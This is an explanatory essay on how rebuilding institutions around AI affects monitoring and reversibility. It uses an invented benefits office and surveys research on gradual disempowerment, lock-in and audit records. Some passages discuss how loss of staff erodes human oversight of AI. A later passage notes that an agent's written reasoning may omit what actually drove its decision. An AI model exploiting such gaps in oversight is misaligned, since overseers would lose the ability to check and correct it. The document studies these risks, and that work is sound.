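# How restructuring institutions around AI affects the ability to monitor and reverse it

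## What it means to rebuild an institution around AI

Process redesign means changing the steps, roles and records of a piece of work so that AI can do it. It differs from adding AI to work that otherwise stays the same, as when an office gives its staff a chatbot for drafting letters. Companies and government departments do both. Redesign matters more to those who later supervise the institution, because it can remove the people, procedures and skills that used to reveal errors. It affects both monitoring and reversibility. Monitoring is the ability of managers, auditors, courts or the public to find out what an institution is doing and whether it is going wrong. Reversibility is the practical ability, within a stated time and cost, to stop an AI system, replace it, or return the work to people or to an earlier process.

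*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) divides the adoption of AI into three stages. In augmentation, AI speeds up single tasks while people still control the order of the work and make the judgements. In automation, staff hand routine tasks to AI, but the forms, queues and approvals around those tasks remain. In reconstruction, the organisation rebuilds the workflow around what AI does well, such as working in parallel and monitoring continuously. It reorders steps, drops them, or turns them into constraints that an auditor can check.

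The attraction of rebuilding around AI is economic. Factories that swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they also rearranged the factory floor, and Rothschild and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, draws the same comparison but notes that electrification required new plants and took decades, whereas workers can try new AI workflows at relatively low cost. A redesign that is inexpensive to start may still be hard to reverse, however, because much of what an organisation gives up is people and habits, not machinery.

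### A claims office before and after

In an invented benefits office, 40 clerks decide 800 claims a week. Each claim passes through five steps. A clerk opens a file and enters the applicant's figures, checks the wages against payslips, and works out the entitlement from a table. A senior colleague countersigns, and the office then pays and sends a letter.

Staff also make informal checks, meaning that they catch or question errors when no written procedure requires it. A clerk finds a monthly rent of £120 odd and phones the applicant, who has put the weekly rent in the monthly box. The senior colleague recognises payslips from a warehouse that counts travel expenses as wages, a mistake that has cost earlier applicants part of their benefit, and sends the file back.

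Suppose the office buys a tool that reads payslips and drafts letters. This counts as adding AI because the clerks still handle every file and both checks remain, though perhaps more rushed.

Suppose instead that the office redesigns the work. Applicants upload their documents to a website. A language model extracts the figures, and other software compares the wages with tax records, calculates the entitlement and pays the claim. A team of three reviews claims where the model's confidence score is low or the award exceeds a limit. The other 37 clerks have moved to different jobs or left, and a rule about the size of the award has replaced the senior colleague's signature.

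The comparison with tax records partly replaced the phone call, and it catches wrong wages more reliably than clerks did. But tax records do not include rent, and £120 is a legible number, so the claim goes through and the applicant gets too little. The designers could have added a rule that sends the applicant a query whenever the rent falls below the local range, but to think of it they would have needed to know that clerks were making those calls. The rule would still miss other things that come up in conversation, such as the applicant having lost the job last week.

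Nothing in the redesigned office replaced the senior colleague's memory of the warehouse. The awards are too small to reach the limit, and if the warehouse reports the same inflated wages to the tax office, the comparison makes them look correct. But once somebody learns of the mistake, the redesigned office can do what the old one couldn't and find every affected claim with a single search, including those that went through while the senior colleague was on holiday.

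### Why a process map misses informal checks

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognize a familiar face without being able to say which features gave it away. Tacit knowledge is know-how of this kind, which people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. It overlaps with informal checks but is not the same thing. A manual could easily include "phone the applicant about the rent", but it is harder to write down which rents deserve a call, because the clerk weighs the figure against the street, the size of the family and a few thousand earlier claims.

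Redesign usually begins with a process map, a diagram or computer model of the current steps. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) describes a method in which designers diagnose weaknesses in a working model of the existing process, then eliminate tasks, reorder them, run them in parallel or merge responsibilities. They simulate the variants, with and without AI, to see which outperform the original. But if the original model omits the phone call, the simulation cannot show the effect of removing it, and the office loses the check without anyone having decided to give it up.

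There is good reason to expect such gaps. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that everyday practice only partly matches the model of the organisation in management's regulations. Practice rests more on conventions, which a group develops gradually because they solve its coordination problems. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view, based on building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for several organisations. It reports that formal documentation rarely covers informal rules and the handling of exceptions, and that agents designed without them work in ideal scenarios but fail in real ones. It recommends involving the people who know the work throughout the design. This would probably have preserved the phone call,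 but it would do less to capture the part of the clerk's judgement that the clerk cannot put into words.

Both works draw on theory and experience. Neither counts how many errors informal checks catch, and how much a redesign loses depends largely on that number. Not all unwritten practices are worth keeping. A clerk who phones some applicants and silently refuses others is also using discretion that the manual doesn't cover.

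### Monitoring from inside and outside

People inside an institution monitor it in the course of their work, by overhearing things, handling each other's files and noticing when a week's work looks wrong. Outsiders such as auditors, courts, journalists and applicants depend mostly on the records the institution keeps and discloses. The old claims office was easier to monitor from inside. The phone call left no record, and a court asking why a claim had failed would have found a form and a signature. The redesigned office can log every extracted figure, every rule applied and every version of the model, which gives outsiders much more to work with if the office keeps the log and discloses it.

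In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) point out that audit trails and sign-offs depend on reviewers who still have the capacity to use them. They say existing governance frameworks do not address whether redesign around AI itself erodes that capacity. In their account, oversight requires competence, time, information and the authority to override.

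Time is the easiest to check. If the three remaining staff in the claims office split all 800 claims between them, they would have nine minutes per claim in a 40-hour week and no time left to correct the bad ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has faced the same problem in practice. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as the company's employees. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. Staff instead began building tools to make the agents' work visible and monitoring the flow of work as a whole. Anthropic was studying itself, and an AI developer is not a typical workplace. Still, any institution whose output grows much faster than its staff has to choose between reading samples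 and relying on more software to read for it.

Competence is lost more slowly. Wu and colleagues note that the tasks best suited to AI are frequent, rule-bound and easy to verify, and that junior staff develop their judgement on the same tasks. A workflow can therefore pass every test of oversight at launch and fail later, even with unchanged procedures, because the junior staff who would have become senior never handled the ordinary claims.

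### Stopping, replacing and restoring

Reversal has three levels: stopping (switching the system off), replacing (changing to another supplier or model), and restoring (resuming the work without AI).

The claims office can stop its system in an afternoon, but claims will keep arriving. At the old rate of 20 claims per clerk per week, three people can decide 60, so the backlog grows by 740 every week. To replace the system, the office must find a supplier whose model can read the same documents, move the records and rules across, and test the result. Meanwhile, it must either keep the old system running or let the backlog grow. To return the work to people, it needs 37 more clerks, a manual that matches current law, and software in which a person can open and calculate a claim. It can buy these, given time. It also needs somebody who knows about the warehouse, and it may have to relearn that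 by repeating the mistake.

So the existence of an off switch is weak evidence of reversibility. How well an office can work after switching the AI off depends partly on its fallback, a tested way to carry on the work when the AI is off or not trusted. Wu and colleagues' definition of meaningful human control includes people being able to continue the work while the system is unavailable. A fallback good enough for a two-day outage may be useless for a permanent return to working without AI. Reversing a system also differs from reversing a decision. The claims office can pay an underpaid applicant the difference next week and still be unable to run without its software. Wu and colleagues use "reversibility" to refer to decisions, meaning that someone can correct an error before it does serious harm.

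Some organisations have no pre-AI way of working to return to. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports much higher rates of intensive AI use among firms founded around or after late 2022, when advanced language models appeared. It infers that these firms built AI into their operations from the start. To work without AI, they would have to invent a process without long-serving staff to consult.

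Three terms from economics describe what stands in the way of a return:

- Switching cost is everything an organisation must spend or lose to move from one way of working to another. For the claims office it includes wages and training, but also the hardship of applicants who wait while the backlog clears.
- Path dependence is a process in which earlier choices narrow or reprice later ones. The office closes its trainee scheme because it needs no trainees, then gives up a floor of its building. Each choice is sensible when the office makes it, and each raises the price of going back.
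- Lock-in is a state in which leaving an arrangement costs so much that an organisation stays although it would now choose differently. Economists have formal models of how it arises.

An office is locked in to an AI system if it keeps the system but would not choose it again when starting afresh. An office that keeps the system because it is better is not locked in, however expensive it would be to go back. Lock-in can also hold an organisation in the old way of working. Rothschild and colleagues warn that firms which only automate existing tasks will settle into systems built around outdated workflows and find it more expensive to rebuild later. The problem is not unique to AI, since organisations have rebuilt themselves around packaged enterprise software for decades.

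### How far organisations have gone

Surveys of business leaders suggest that redesign is common. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Of their companies, 34% were starting to transform products, processes or business models deeply, 30% were redesigning key processes, and 37% used AI with little or no change to existing processes. Yet 84% had not redesigned jobs around AI, which is possible if companies rebuild a few processes and leave most job descriptions unchanged. The figures also suggest that many of the people who know the older work are still in their jobs.

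The consulting firm McKinsey asked a similar question in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines "high performers" as the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, up from 55% a year earlier, compared with one-quarter of other respondents. That works out to a little under three in ten overall. There were only 92 high performers, and the comparison cannot show whether redesign produced the profits or profitable firms could better afford to redesign. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring,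 which keeps current experts in their jobs but leaves fewer people to succeed them.

All three publishers sell AI or advice about it, and they mostly hear from organisations already committed to it. Official statistics cover ordinary firms and give much lower figures. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower reports that 28.5% of firms have adopted AI in some form and only 3.8% have fully integrated it into core business processes, while 18.9% of firms redesigned roles after adopting AI and 6.2% cut headcount. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses from about 117,000 US businesses, roughly a tenth of those that the Census Bureau approached between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18% used AI. Two-thirds of these users used it only to assist with tasks, and 71% of firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number. In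 Britain, the share of businesses using AI rose from 12% to 35% between 2023 and 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). The Office for National Statistics, which ran the survey, found that the average number of AI technologies per adopter had barely changed.

Thorough redesign is still a minority practice, concentrated among the heaviest users of AI, and most institutions have not yet decided on it. The figures count redesigns but do not measure which checks disappeared or whether institutions could return to the old way of working.

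### Three views of what follows

Critics of redesign argue that it removes human checks nobody had recorded, and then becomes impossible to reverse as staff leave and skills fade. Defenders of standardisation, which means handling cases alike by using a fixed sequence of steps and fixed data fields, reply that standard processes and digital records improve control. They argue that the old claims office was never as well supervised as its staff believed, and that a search that finds every warehouse claim is more useful than one colleague's memory. A third view, which concerns reversal more than monitoring, holds that institutions reverse a change when they benefit from doing so. On this view, an organisation that keeps its AI system most likely does so because the system works better than what it replaced.

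The dispute over monitoring depends on how many errors informal checks used to catch, whether designers can find those checks before removing them, and whether anyone still has the time and knowledge to use the new records. The dispute over reversal depends on whether the difficulty of going back grows faster than the losses from staying, and on who bears those losses. The claims office saves 37 salaries every month, while the loss falls on the applicant who put the weekly rent in the wrong box and may never find out that the office used to phone about such mistakes.

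## The case that redesign removes human checks and closes the way back

Critics of redesign begin with why institutions serve people at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and judgement, so they must keep enough people willing to cooperate, and those people shape how the work gets done. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment. They suspect it may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an institution without it.

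They fear that humanity could permanently lose influence over whole economies, cultures and states, but the mechanism also applies to a single office. Officials apply rules with some discretion, and police officers and soldiers can question or refuse an order. Suppose a minister tells the 40 clerks in the claims office to reject every form with a misspelled address. A few would refuse, many would phone the applicant for a correction, and somebody would probably call a newspaper. In the redesigned office, one person changes a rule in the software, and the three reviewers never see the rejected claims because the model was confident about them.

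No state has yet replaced its officials with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a historical parallel. These states live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes, and they tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The parallel supports the idea that governments listen to the people they need. It applies less well to replacing officials, because a state with oil money can do without taxpayers but still needs clerks.

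### Four pressures to hand the work over

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would lead firms to give up these checks without anyone planning it, beginning with competition. As AI gets better at decisions such as choosing suppliers or allocating stock, a firm that has people approve each one becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals. It then relaxes its oversight or loses business. Even a manager who thinks the checks are worthwhile may remove them, because customers can see the higher price but not the checks behind it.

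AI is also easier to scale than human expertise, which adds to the pressure. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run the copies through the night. Investors therefore favour businesses that can grow by adding software. This growth also makes it harder to go back. If the redesigned claims office doubles its work to 1,600 claims a week, it would need 80 clerks to return to the old way of working, twice as many as it ever had.

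Gaps in regulation further favor AI over human workers. Employers must pay people a minimum wage, make social contributions and meet safety standards. Kulveit and colleagues overstated the contrast when they wrote in 2025 that AI operated in a regulatory vacuum, since the EU and China had already passed binding rules on AI. But such rules do not add social contributions to the cost of running a language model.

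The fourth pressure, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, matters most for reversibility. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students choose other careers. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a further reason to automate. This can start before any software works. If the claims office closes its trainee scheme on the day it announces the redesign, and the project fails two years later, the office will have missed two years of new clerks.

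Governments have their own incentives to adopt AI, and Kulveit and colleagues mention rivalry between states, lower administrative costs and tighter control. An AI system that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build up a power base or defy its superiors on grounds of conscience. A minister might welcome all of this, but replacing clerks with such a system also removes the ones who would refuse an unlawful order.

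Kulveit and colleagues argue that courts, regulators and voters may not step in, because influence between institutions can also work against the public, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and culture. Regulators face the same pressure to automate as everyone else, and a review of AI decisions may itself depend on more AI. The case rests on argument and historical examples. They propose ways to measure the process, such as tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but do not report such measurements.

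### Expertise, dissent and contact between colleagues

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, reach a harsher conclusion, which they apply to existing AI. The *UC Law Journal* published their article in 2026, and the revised abstract of June 2026 still calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By an institution they mean the norms and often tacit understandings that guide people in a field such as law or medicine, as distinct from an organisation, such as a court or hospital, which has formal roles and resources. On this definition, a redesign could damage an institution without changing the organisation chart.

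Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. When one employee replaces another, the newcomer learns the predecessor's know-how and adapts it to changed circumstances. If software takes over instead, nobody receives the know-how and the person who had it stops practising. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions lose even when the AI is right, because staff become less skilled and less valued. When it is wrong, staff have to find and repair its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outperform people, whereas Hartzog and Silbey stress its errors, so the argument about lost skills does not depend on how well AI performs.

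Hartzog and Silbey's second charge is that AI short-circuits decisions by cutting out the points where people reflect, object or disagree. A rule that staff once argued about becomes a software setting. If an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, the patient may learn only that care now costs more, not whether there was a good reason. Hartzog and Silbey also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile launch to his superiors. The warning turned out to be a system error. His refusal was an informal check with very high stakes, but one success cannot show how often such refusals help, since people also disregard real alarms.

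Third, they argue that AI isolates people from each other. Staff who consult a machine talk less to colleagues, so they lose practice in handling disagreement and also lose the shared purpose that makes people willing to raise a problem. In the claims office, the knowledge about the warehouse survived because two people handled the same file. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that creates work for the recipient. Of these, 54% came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. The survey is about colleagues using AI badly in ordinary jobs, so it is weak evidence about an office where the colleagues are gone.

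### Permission to withdraw and the ability to do so

Political scientists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a ministry, gives a task to an agent, such as a contractor, whose work it cannot fully observe and whose aims may differ from its own. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend the theory to AI. In their account, an AI system has no self-interest, but biased training data or a badly specified goal can still make its output differ from what the ministry wants. They identify three problems for the ministry: assessability (whether anyone can understand the decisions), contestability (whether anyone can challenge them) and dependency (whether the ministry can take the task back).

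Dependency gets worse with time. A ministry wants the most capable agent available, but the more the agent's competence exceeds its own, the harder it finds the agent's work to judge or override. If it also cuts the staff who used to do the task, it loses the people who could trace a systematic error or take over if the system were switched off. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early savings encourage wider use before the drawbacks appear. They list both sunk costs and lost capability as obstacles to withdrawal. Only lost capability makes withdrawal more expensive, because someone has to pay to rebuild it, but money already spent may make a minister reluctant to admit the waste.

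None of this changes the ministry's legal position. Its contract may give it a nominal right to withdraw at 90 days' notice, but it has a practical right only if it could cancel and still get the work done. In the claims office, that practical right would shrink over time. Six months after the redesign, most of the 37 clerks have jobs nearby and remember the rules. After five years, many have retired, the law has changed twice and the tables in the old manual are wrong.

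Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction about far larger risks in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower anyone, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They say the danger begins when these no longer offer a realistic route back. This test is more precise than asking how much work an institution has handed over, because two offices with identical software can differ greatly in how easily they could manage without it.

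### How people react to losing the way back

Wuttke and colleagues tested how the public responds to these problems with an experiment in Britain, analysing answers from 1,198 people. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions. One described officials doing the work by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes. Another described AI doing routine work faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated the benefits of AI and each added a paragraph on either dependency, contestability or assessability.

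In the dependency version for tax, which closely resembles the critics' account, the authority lays off many auditors, and people at first welcome this as a sensible saving. Systematic errors then appear in the returns of self-employed people, and nobody left at the authority has the expertise to find the cause. Experts warn that returning to human auditing is hardly possible because the qualified staff and their accumulated knowledge are gone.

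Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The dependency version raised that sense much further, from 4.14 among those who read about human officials to 5.43, and the other two warnings had almost the same effect. The dependency version also raised the share of people above the middle of the scale from 45.4% to 81.6%. All three warnings reduced trust, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read one wanted the state to use less AI.

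The experiment shows that people dislike irreversible dependence when somebody describes it to them. It cannot show that governments become dependent, because the researchers wrote the dependence into the story. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel that matched the population on sex, age and political affiliation but was not a random sample. The comparison was also uneven, because the description of human officials included delays and small mistakes but no scandal. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to bad news about government in general. A story about human auditors who had wrongly fined thousands of people would have helped to separate that reaction from dislike of dependence.

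### The argument as a causal chain

Put together, the critics' case runs through five steps.

1. Standard inputs. An organisation fixes what people can enter and in what order, so that software can process each case. Surveys have observed this, although thorough redesign is still uncommon.
2. Lost checks. Anything that does not fit the fields, or does not appear on the process map, drops out of the work. Bandara and colleagues' experience of building AI agents supports this step, but it does not show how many errors the lost checks used to catch.
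3. Lost staff. The work that remains on paper needs fewer people, so the organisation cuts jobs or stops filling them. Surveys and interviews with companies have observed this on a modest scale, partly as reduced hiring.
4. Lost skills. Those who stay stop practising, and beginners never learn. Rousse and Scapini (2026), writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, say that AI so far appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to form the judgement needed to guide it. Researchers have also measured skill erosion directly in some occupations.
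5. Costly return. Restoring the work becomes so expensive that the organisation is locked in. For this step Wuttke and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues rely on theory. They do not document an institution that tried to go back and could not.

The order is a simplification. Jobs disappear mainly because of the same redesign that removes checks, and each clerk who leaves takes a few more unwritten checks with them. The last step can also reinforce the first, because an organisation that cannot leave its system has a strong reason to fit more of its work around that system.

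A sequence of steps can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition in a sequence like this needs its own evidence, since support for one does not carry over to the next. For example, if each of the four transitions occurred in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the full sequence would occur in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of cases. In practice the transitions are probably linked, because an office that cuts staff deeply is also likely to stop training. If exactly the same offices went through every transition, the figure would be 70%. The gap between 24% and 70% is large enough that evidence on single steps cannot establish how common the full sequence is.

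### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out how societies notice a change, argue about it and fight it, and so treat the public as onlookers. Jedlička lists social mechanisms that could redirect or reverse the process. People interpret a technology before they feel its full effects. They also organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America struck for protective rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, and the EU's tradition of employment protection may soften the shock of lost jobs. The "social singularity" of the title is an expected sudden social reaction to advanced AI that has not yet happened.

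The survey by Wuttke and colleagues supports this objection as much as it supports the critics. Roughly two-thirds of the people who read about the risks wanted less AI, which suggests that the public is not passive, although answering a questionnaire takes far less effort than going on strike.

Resistance most directly affects the loss of staff. Workers know when their jobs are at risk, and unions can bargain over redundancies or insist on a minimum number of staff, which would also slow the loss of skills. Political pressure could also make governments pay to reverse a redesign when managers would avoid doing so. Resistance is much less likely to save informal checks, because few people know they exist, and the people affected, such as the applicant whose rent nobody queried, have no reason to protest.

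Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer when they note that unions lose leverage once employers have an AI alternative to human labour, since a strike works by withholding something the employer needs. If they are right, resistance is strongest while the claims office still has its clerks and weakens as going back to them becomes expensive. Jedlička doesn't specify when resistance would succeed, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

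Jedlička does not dispute the last step of the chain either. The paper treats path dependence and lock-in as real mechanisms, which can stem from routines, sunk costs and historical accidents more than from technical merit. Its examples include the British railway gauge, which an Act of Parliament settled in 1846. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise to defend it. The claims office's three reviewers and its software supplier might then oppose a return to the old system for the same reason the clerks once opposed the redesign.

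### Compared with what?

Hartzog and Silbey's critics mostly raise a different objection. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that they compare AI with idealized courts, universities and newspapers. Real ones are often slow, opaque or closed to people without money. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help, so comparing AI with a competent lawyer is misleading. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but Perlman wants them to ask when AI might repair the damage.

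This objection concerns the loss of checks. If the old checks caught few errors, or caught them only for applicants whom the clerk happened to like, then losing them matters less and the old system isn't worth returning to. The objection doesn't answer the concerns about lost skills and the difficulty of returning, because an organisation can forget how to do mediocre work as easily as good work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a narrower criticism. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he praises the article but says its argument applies to current approaches to AI, not to every imaginable kind. Better systems might therefore avoid some of the problems it describes, although staff would still get out of practice, perhaps faster.

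Paul Horwitz, a law professor who reviewed both articles for Jotwell in April 2026, finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. Perlman weighs costs and benefits case by case, but Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey as making a precautionary argument, in which a loss that is both catastrophic and irreversible justifies strong measures even before anyone can prove it will happen. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for the claims office if undoing a bad redesign takes a year of disruption. If nobody can undo it, the office should require much better evidence before it dismisses the clerks.

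Horwitz questions how much of the decline AI has caused, since trust in institutions and respect for their roles and rules were weakening well before language models arrived. Horwitz gives the example of the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters in the news section campaigned against the editor of the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave way. On this view, AI speeds up a decline that had already begun. That weakens the claim that redesign causes the loss of staff and skills, since budget cuts and poor management can cause both without any software. The earlier decline also makes recovery harder than the chain implies. If the claims office had stopped training clerks ten years before it bought the system, switching the system off would not restore the training.

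## The case that standard processes and digital records improve control

Defenders of standardisation doubt that the old claims office was ever well controlled. Its informal checks reached only some applicants. Whether anyone queried a weekly rent entered in the monthly box depended on which of the 40 clerks opened the file, how busy that clerk was, and perhaps what the clerk thought of the applicant's surname. A clerk who took bribes could leave the same paperwork as an honest one. Since nobody had written the checks down, managers couldn't count them, test them or teach them to the whole office. A software rule applies to every claim. An auditor can read it and test it on a thousand old claims, and the office can correct it for everybody on the same day. Any mistake in the rule also affects every claim, so the argument depends on somebody finding the mistake.

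### From written files to redesigned work

The German sociologist Max Weber made a version of this argument in the early twentieth century, in an essay on bureaucracy reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*. Weber describes offices in which trained, salaried officials follow general rules, keep written files and answer to superiors who hear appeals. In earlier systems, rulers granted favours person by person, and some officials bought their posts and lived off what they collected. Files and rules give an outsider something to check. Weber says that, in principle, every bureaucratic act has a reason that people can debate, because the official has either applied a rule or weighed means against ends.

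Real offices fall short of this model of administration. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, notes that later readers made the term a synonym for traditional bureaucracy. Weber also warned that because officials serve an impersonal purpose, their organisation will work for anyone who gains control of it, and an occupying army need only replace the people at the top. That counts against the critics' hope that clerks would refuse a minister's unlawful order. If Weber is right, most clerks would obey, and replacing them with software removes a weaker safeguard than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

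Michael Hammer, who ran a consulting firm, shifted the argument from rules to the design of work. His *Reengineering Work* (1990) urged companies to replace old procedures instead of using computers to speed them up. Many of those procedures had never been designed. In one of Hammer's examples, a firm sends foreign accounts to the corner desk because Mary, who sat there 20 years ago, spoke French. Critics of redesign see unwritten practice as a store of knowledge, but Hammer thought most of it had merely outlasted its purpose, and he wanted redesign teams to ask why each step existed. Canada's federal auditor has likewise advised simplifying rules before building software around them.

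Hammer's main example is the department at Ford that paid suppliers in North America. More than 500 people worked there. For each purchase, they compared 14 items of data across the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, and they spent most of their time investigating mismatches. Ford then told suppliers to stop sending invoices. Under the new process, a purchasing agent entered the order in a database, a clerk on the loading dock checked the delivery against it, and the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, it cut the staff by 75%. Two of the general principles Hammer drew from such cases were to capture information once, at its source, and to build controls into the process so that fewer people have to inspect it afterwards.

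Hammer also reports that Ford's financial information became more accurate because the financial and physical records no longer disagreed. But two records that come from the same entry will agree even when the entry is wrong. If a purchasing agent types $12 for a part that costs $10, Ford pays $12, whereas previously an invoice for $10 would have exposed the error. One supplier kept printing invoices, which it never sent, as an independent check on Ford's payments, but a supplier has more reason to report underpayment than overpayment. Hammer, who sold advice on redesign, doesn't say how many errors the old investigations had caught. The example clearly shows staff savings, but it doesn't establish that control improved.

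### Detecting bias in people and in software

Discrimination law is a better test of the argument, because courts have long struggled to establish why someone chose one person over another. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software can make this easier. A manager who turned down a job applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. The paper cites an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. Statistics often cannot settle the matter either. If a firm has hired 10 people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, nobody can find two candidates who differ only in race or sex.

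The argument concerns models that learn from past cases to predict an outcome, such as how well an applicant will perform. It distinguishes the software that scores each applicant (the screener) from the software that builds the screener from past data (the trainer). An investigator with access to the screener can change one fact about an applicant, run it again and see whether the decision changes. Access to the trainer lets the investigator see which outcome the designers chose to predict, which information they supplied and which past cases they used. An outside team can also repeat the training with the same materials. If the team's screener predicts much better than the firm's, the firm was careless or has hidden something.

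Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that any bias in the screener must come from those human choices, since the rest is mechanical. Suppose a police force trains a model on its past officers and defines success as making arrests. The model will favour applicants who resemble officers with many arrests over those who would get on well with the neighbourhood. A human recruiter might have the same preference without stating it, but designers have to specify the outcome before they can build a model.

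There is also evidence that unaided human judgement is uneven. A study of five years of New York City court cases compared judges' decisions to release or detain defendants before trial with a model's estimates of who would fail to return to court. Judges detained many low-risk people and released many high-risk ones. Following the model could have reduced the jail population by 42% with no increase in missed court dates. This projection relies on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back. Still, a gap that large makes it hard to assume that experienced people catch most of what matters.

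Standard processes and digital records do not improve control automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules on keeping and disclosing data, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Some systems are retrained so often that nobody stores a copy of the version that made a given decision. Private suppliers prefer to keep their methods secret. Public agencies that cannot pay for updates may go on using predictions based on outdated population data.

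Only part of the argument applies to the claims office, which rents a general language model from a supplier. The office has no access to the training data and could not repeat the training. It can submit the same claim under two surnames and compare the results, as long as the supplier still offers the version used to decide the original claim.

### Controls inside the workflow

Rothschild and colleagues extend the case to AI agents. They propose that organisations build governance into a workflow when they redesign it, instead of adding it later. In the old claims office, a manual required clerks to check wages, and the senior colleague had to trust that they had done so. In a rebuilt office, the software could block a payment until the wages matched tax records, and record each blocked payment. The designers would also limit what each agent may do and name the person responsible for that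 agent.

Rothschild and colleagues say that people need to be able to inspect what AI agents did, evaluate the results, respond to failures and obtain redress. They describe the conditions for this, including monitoring, incident procedures and liability rules, as underdeveloped in most fields. They expect most firms to limit agents to assisting and advising until such arrangements become routine. All of them work at Microsoft, which sells AI, and their paper is a proposal without data.

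The technical basis for the proposal is sound, however, because agents can leave far more detailed records than people do. The program that runs an agent handles all the text the agent exchanges with its model and every command it sends to other software, and can save all of it. The record can include the agent's instructions, the documents it opened, the figures it copied, the drafts it discarded, and the time and model version for each step. When a clerk decides a claim, nobody can later establish which pages the clerk read, or whether the clerk considered phoning the applicant but decided against it.

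An agent's log is weaker evidence of why it did something than of what it did. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text is also model output and may omit what determined the decision. A clerk's explanation can be unreliable in the same way. The log also covers only what passed through the software, so it has no entry for a question that nobody thought to ask.

### What central records leave out

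In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) describes how governments made societies "legible" to distant officials by giving people permanent surnames, registering land and standardising weights and measures. He compares the resulting records to abridged maps, which show only what interested the officials who ordered them. Governments then used their power to make the country match these records.

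Scott's essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* recounts the history of scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials valued forests for their timber revenue. Foresters sorted sample trees into five size classes, calculated the yield of each and drew up tables of how much to cut. Later they replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, all the same age, which crews could count and manage by simple rules. For nearly a century the new forests produced steady yields at low cost. Then growth declined steeply, because the new forests had used up the soil that the old forest's undergrowth, dead wood, insects and birds had helped build up.

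The foresters kept excellent records, which correctly showed success for decades. More detailed timber tables would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in something the foresters did not measure. A redesigned institution can go wrong in the same way if it tracks the number, speed and cost of the claims it settles but loses the knowledge that made its decisions right.

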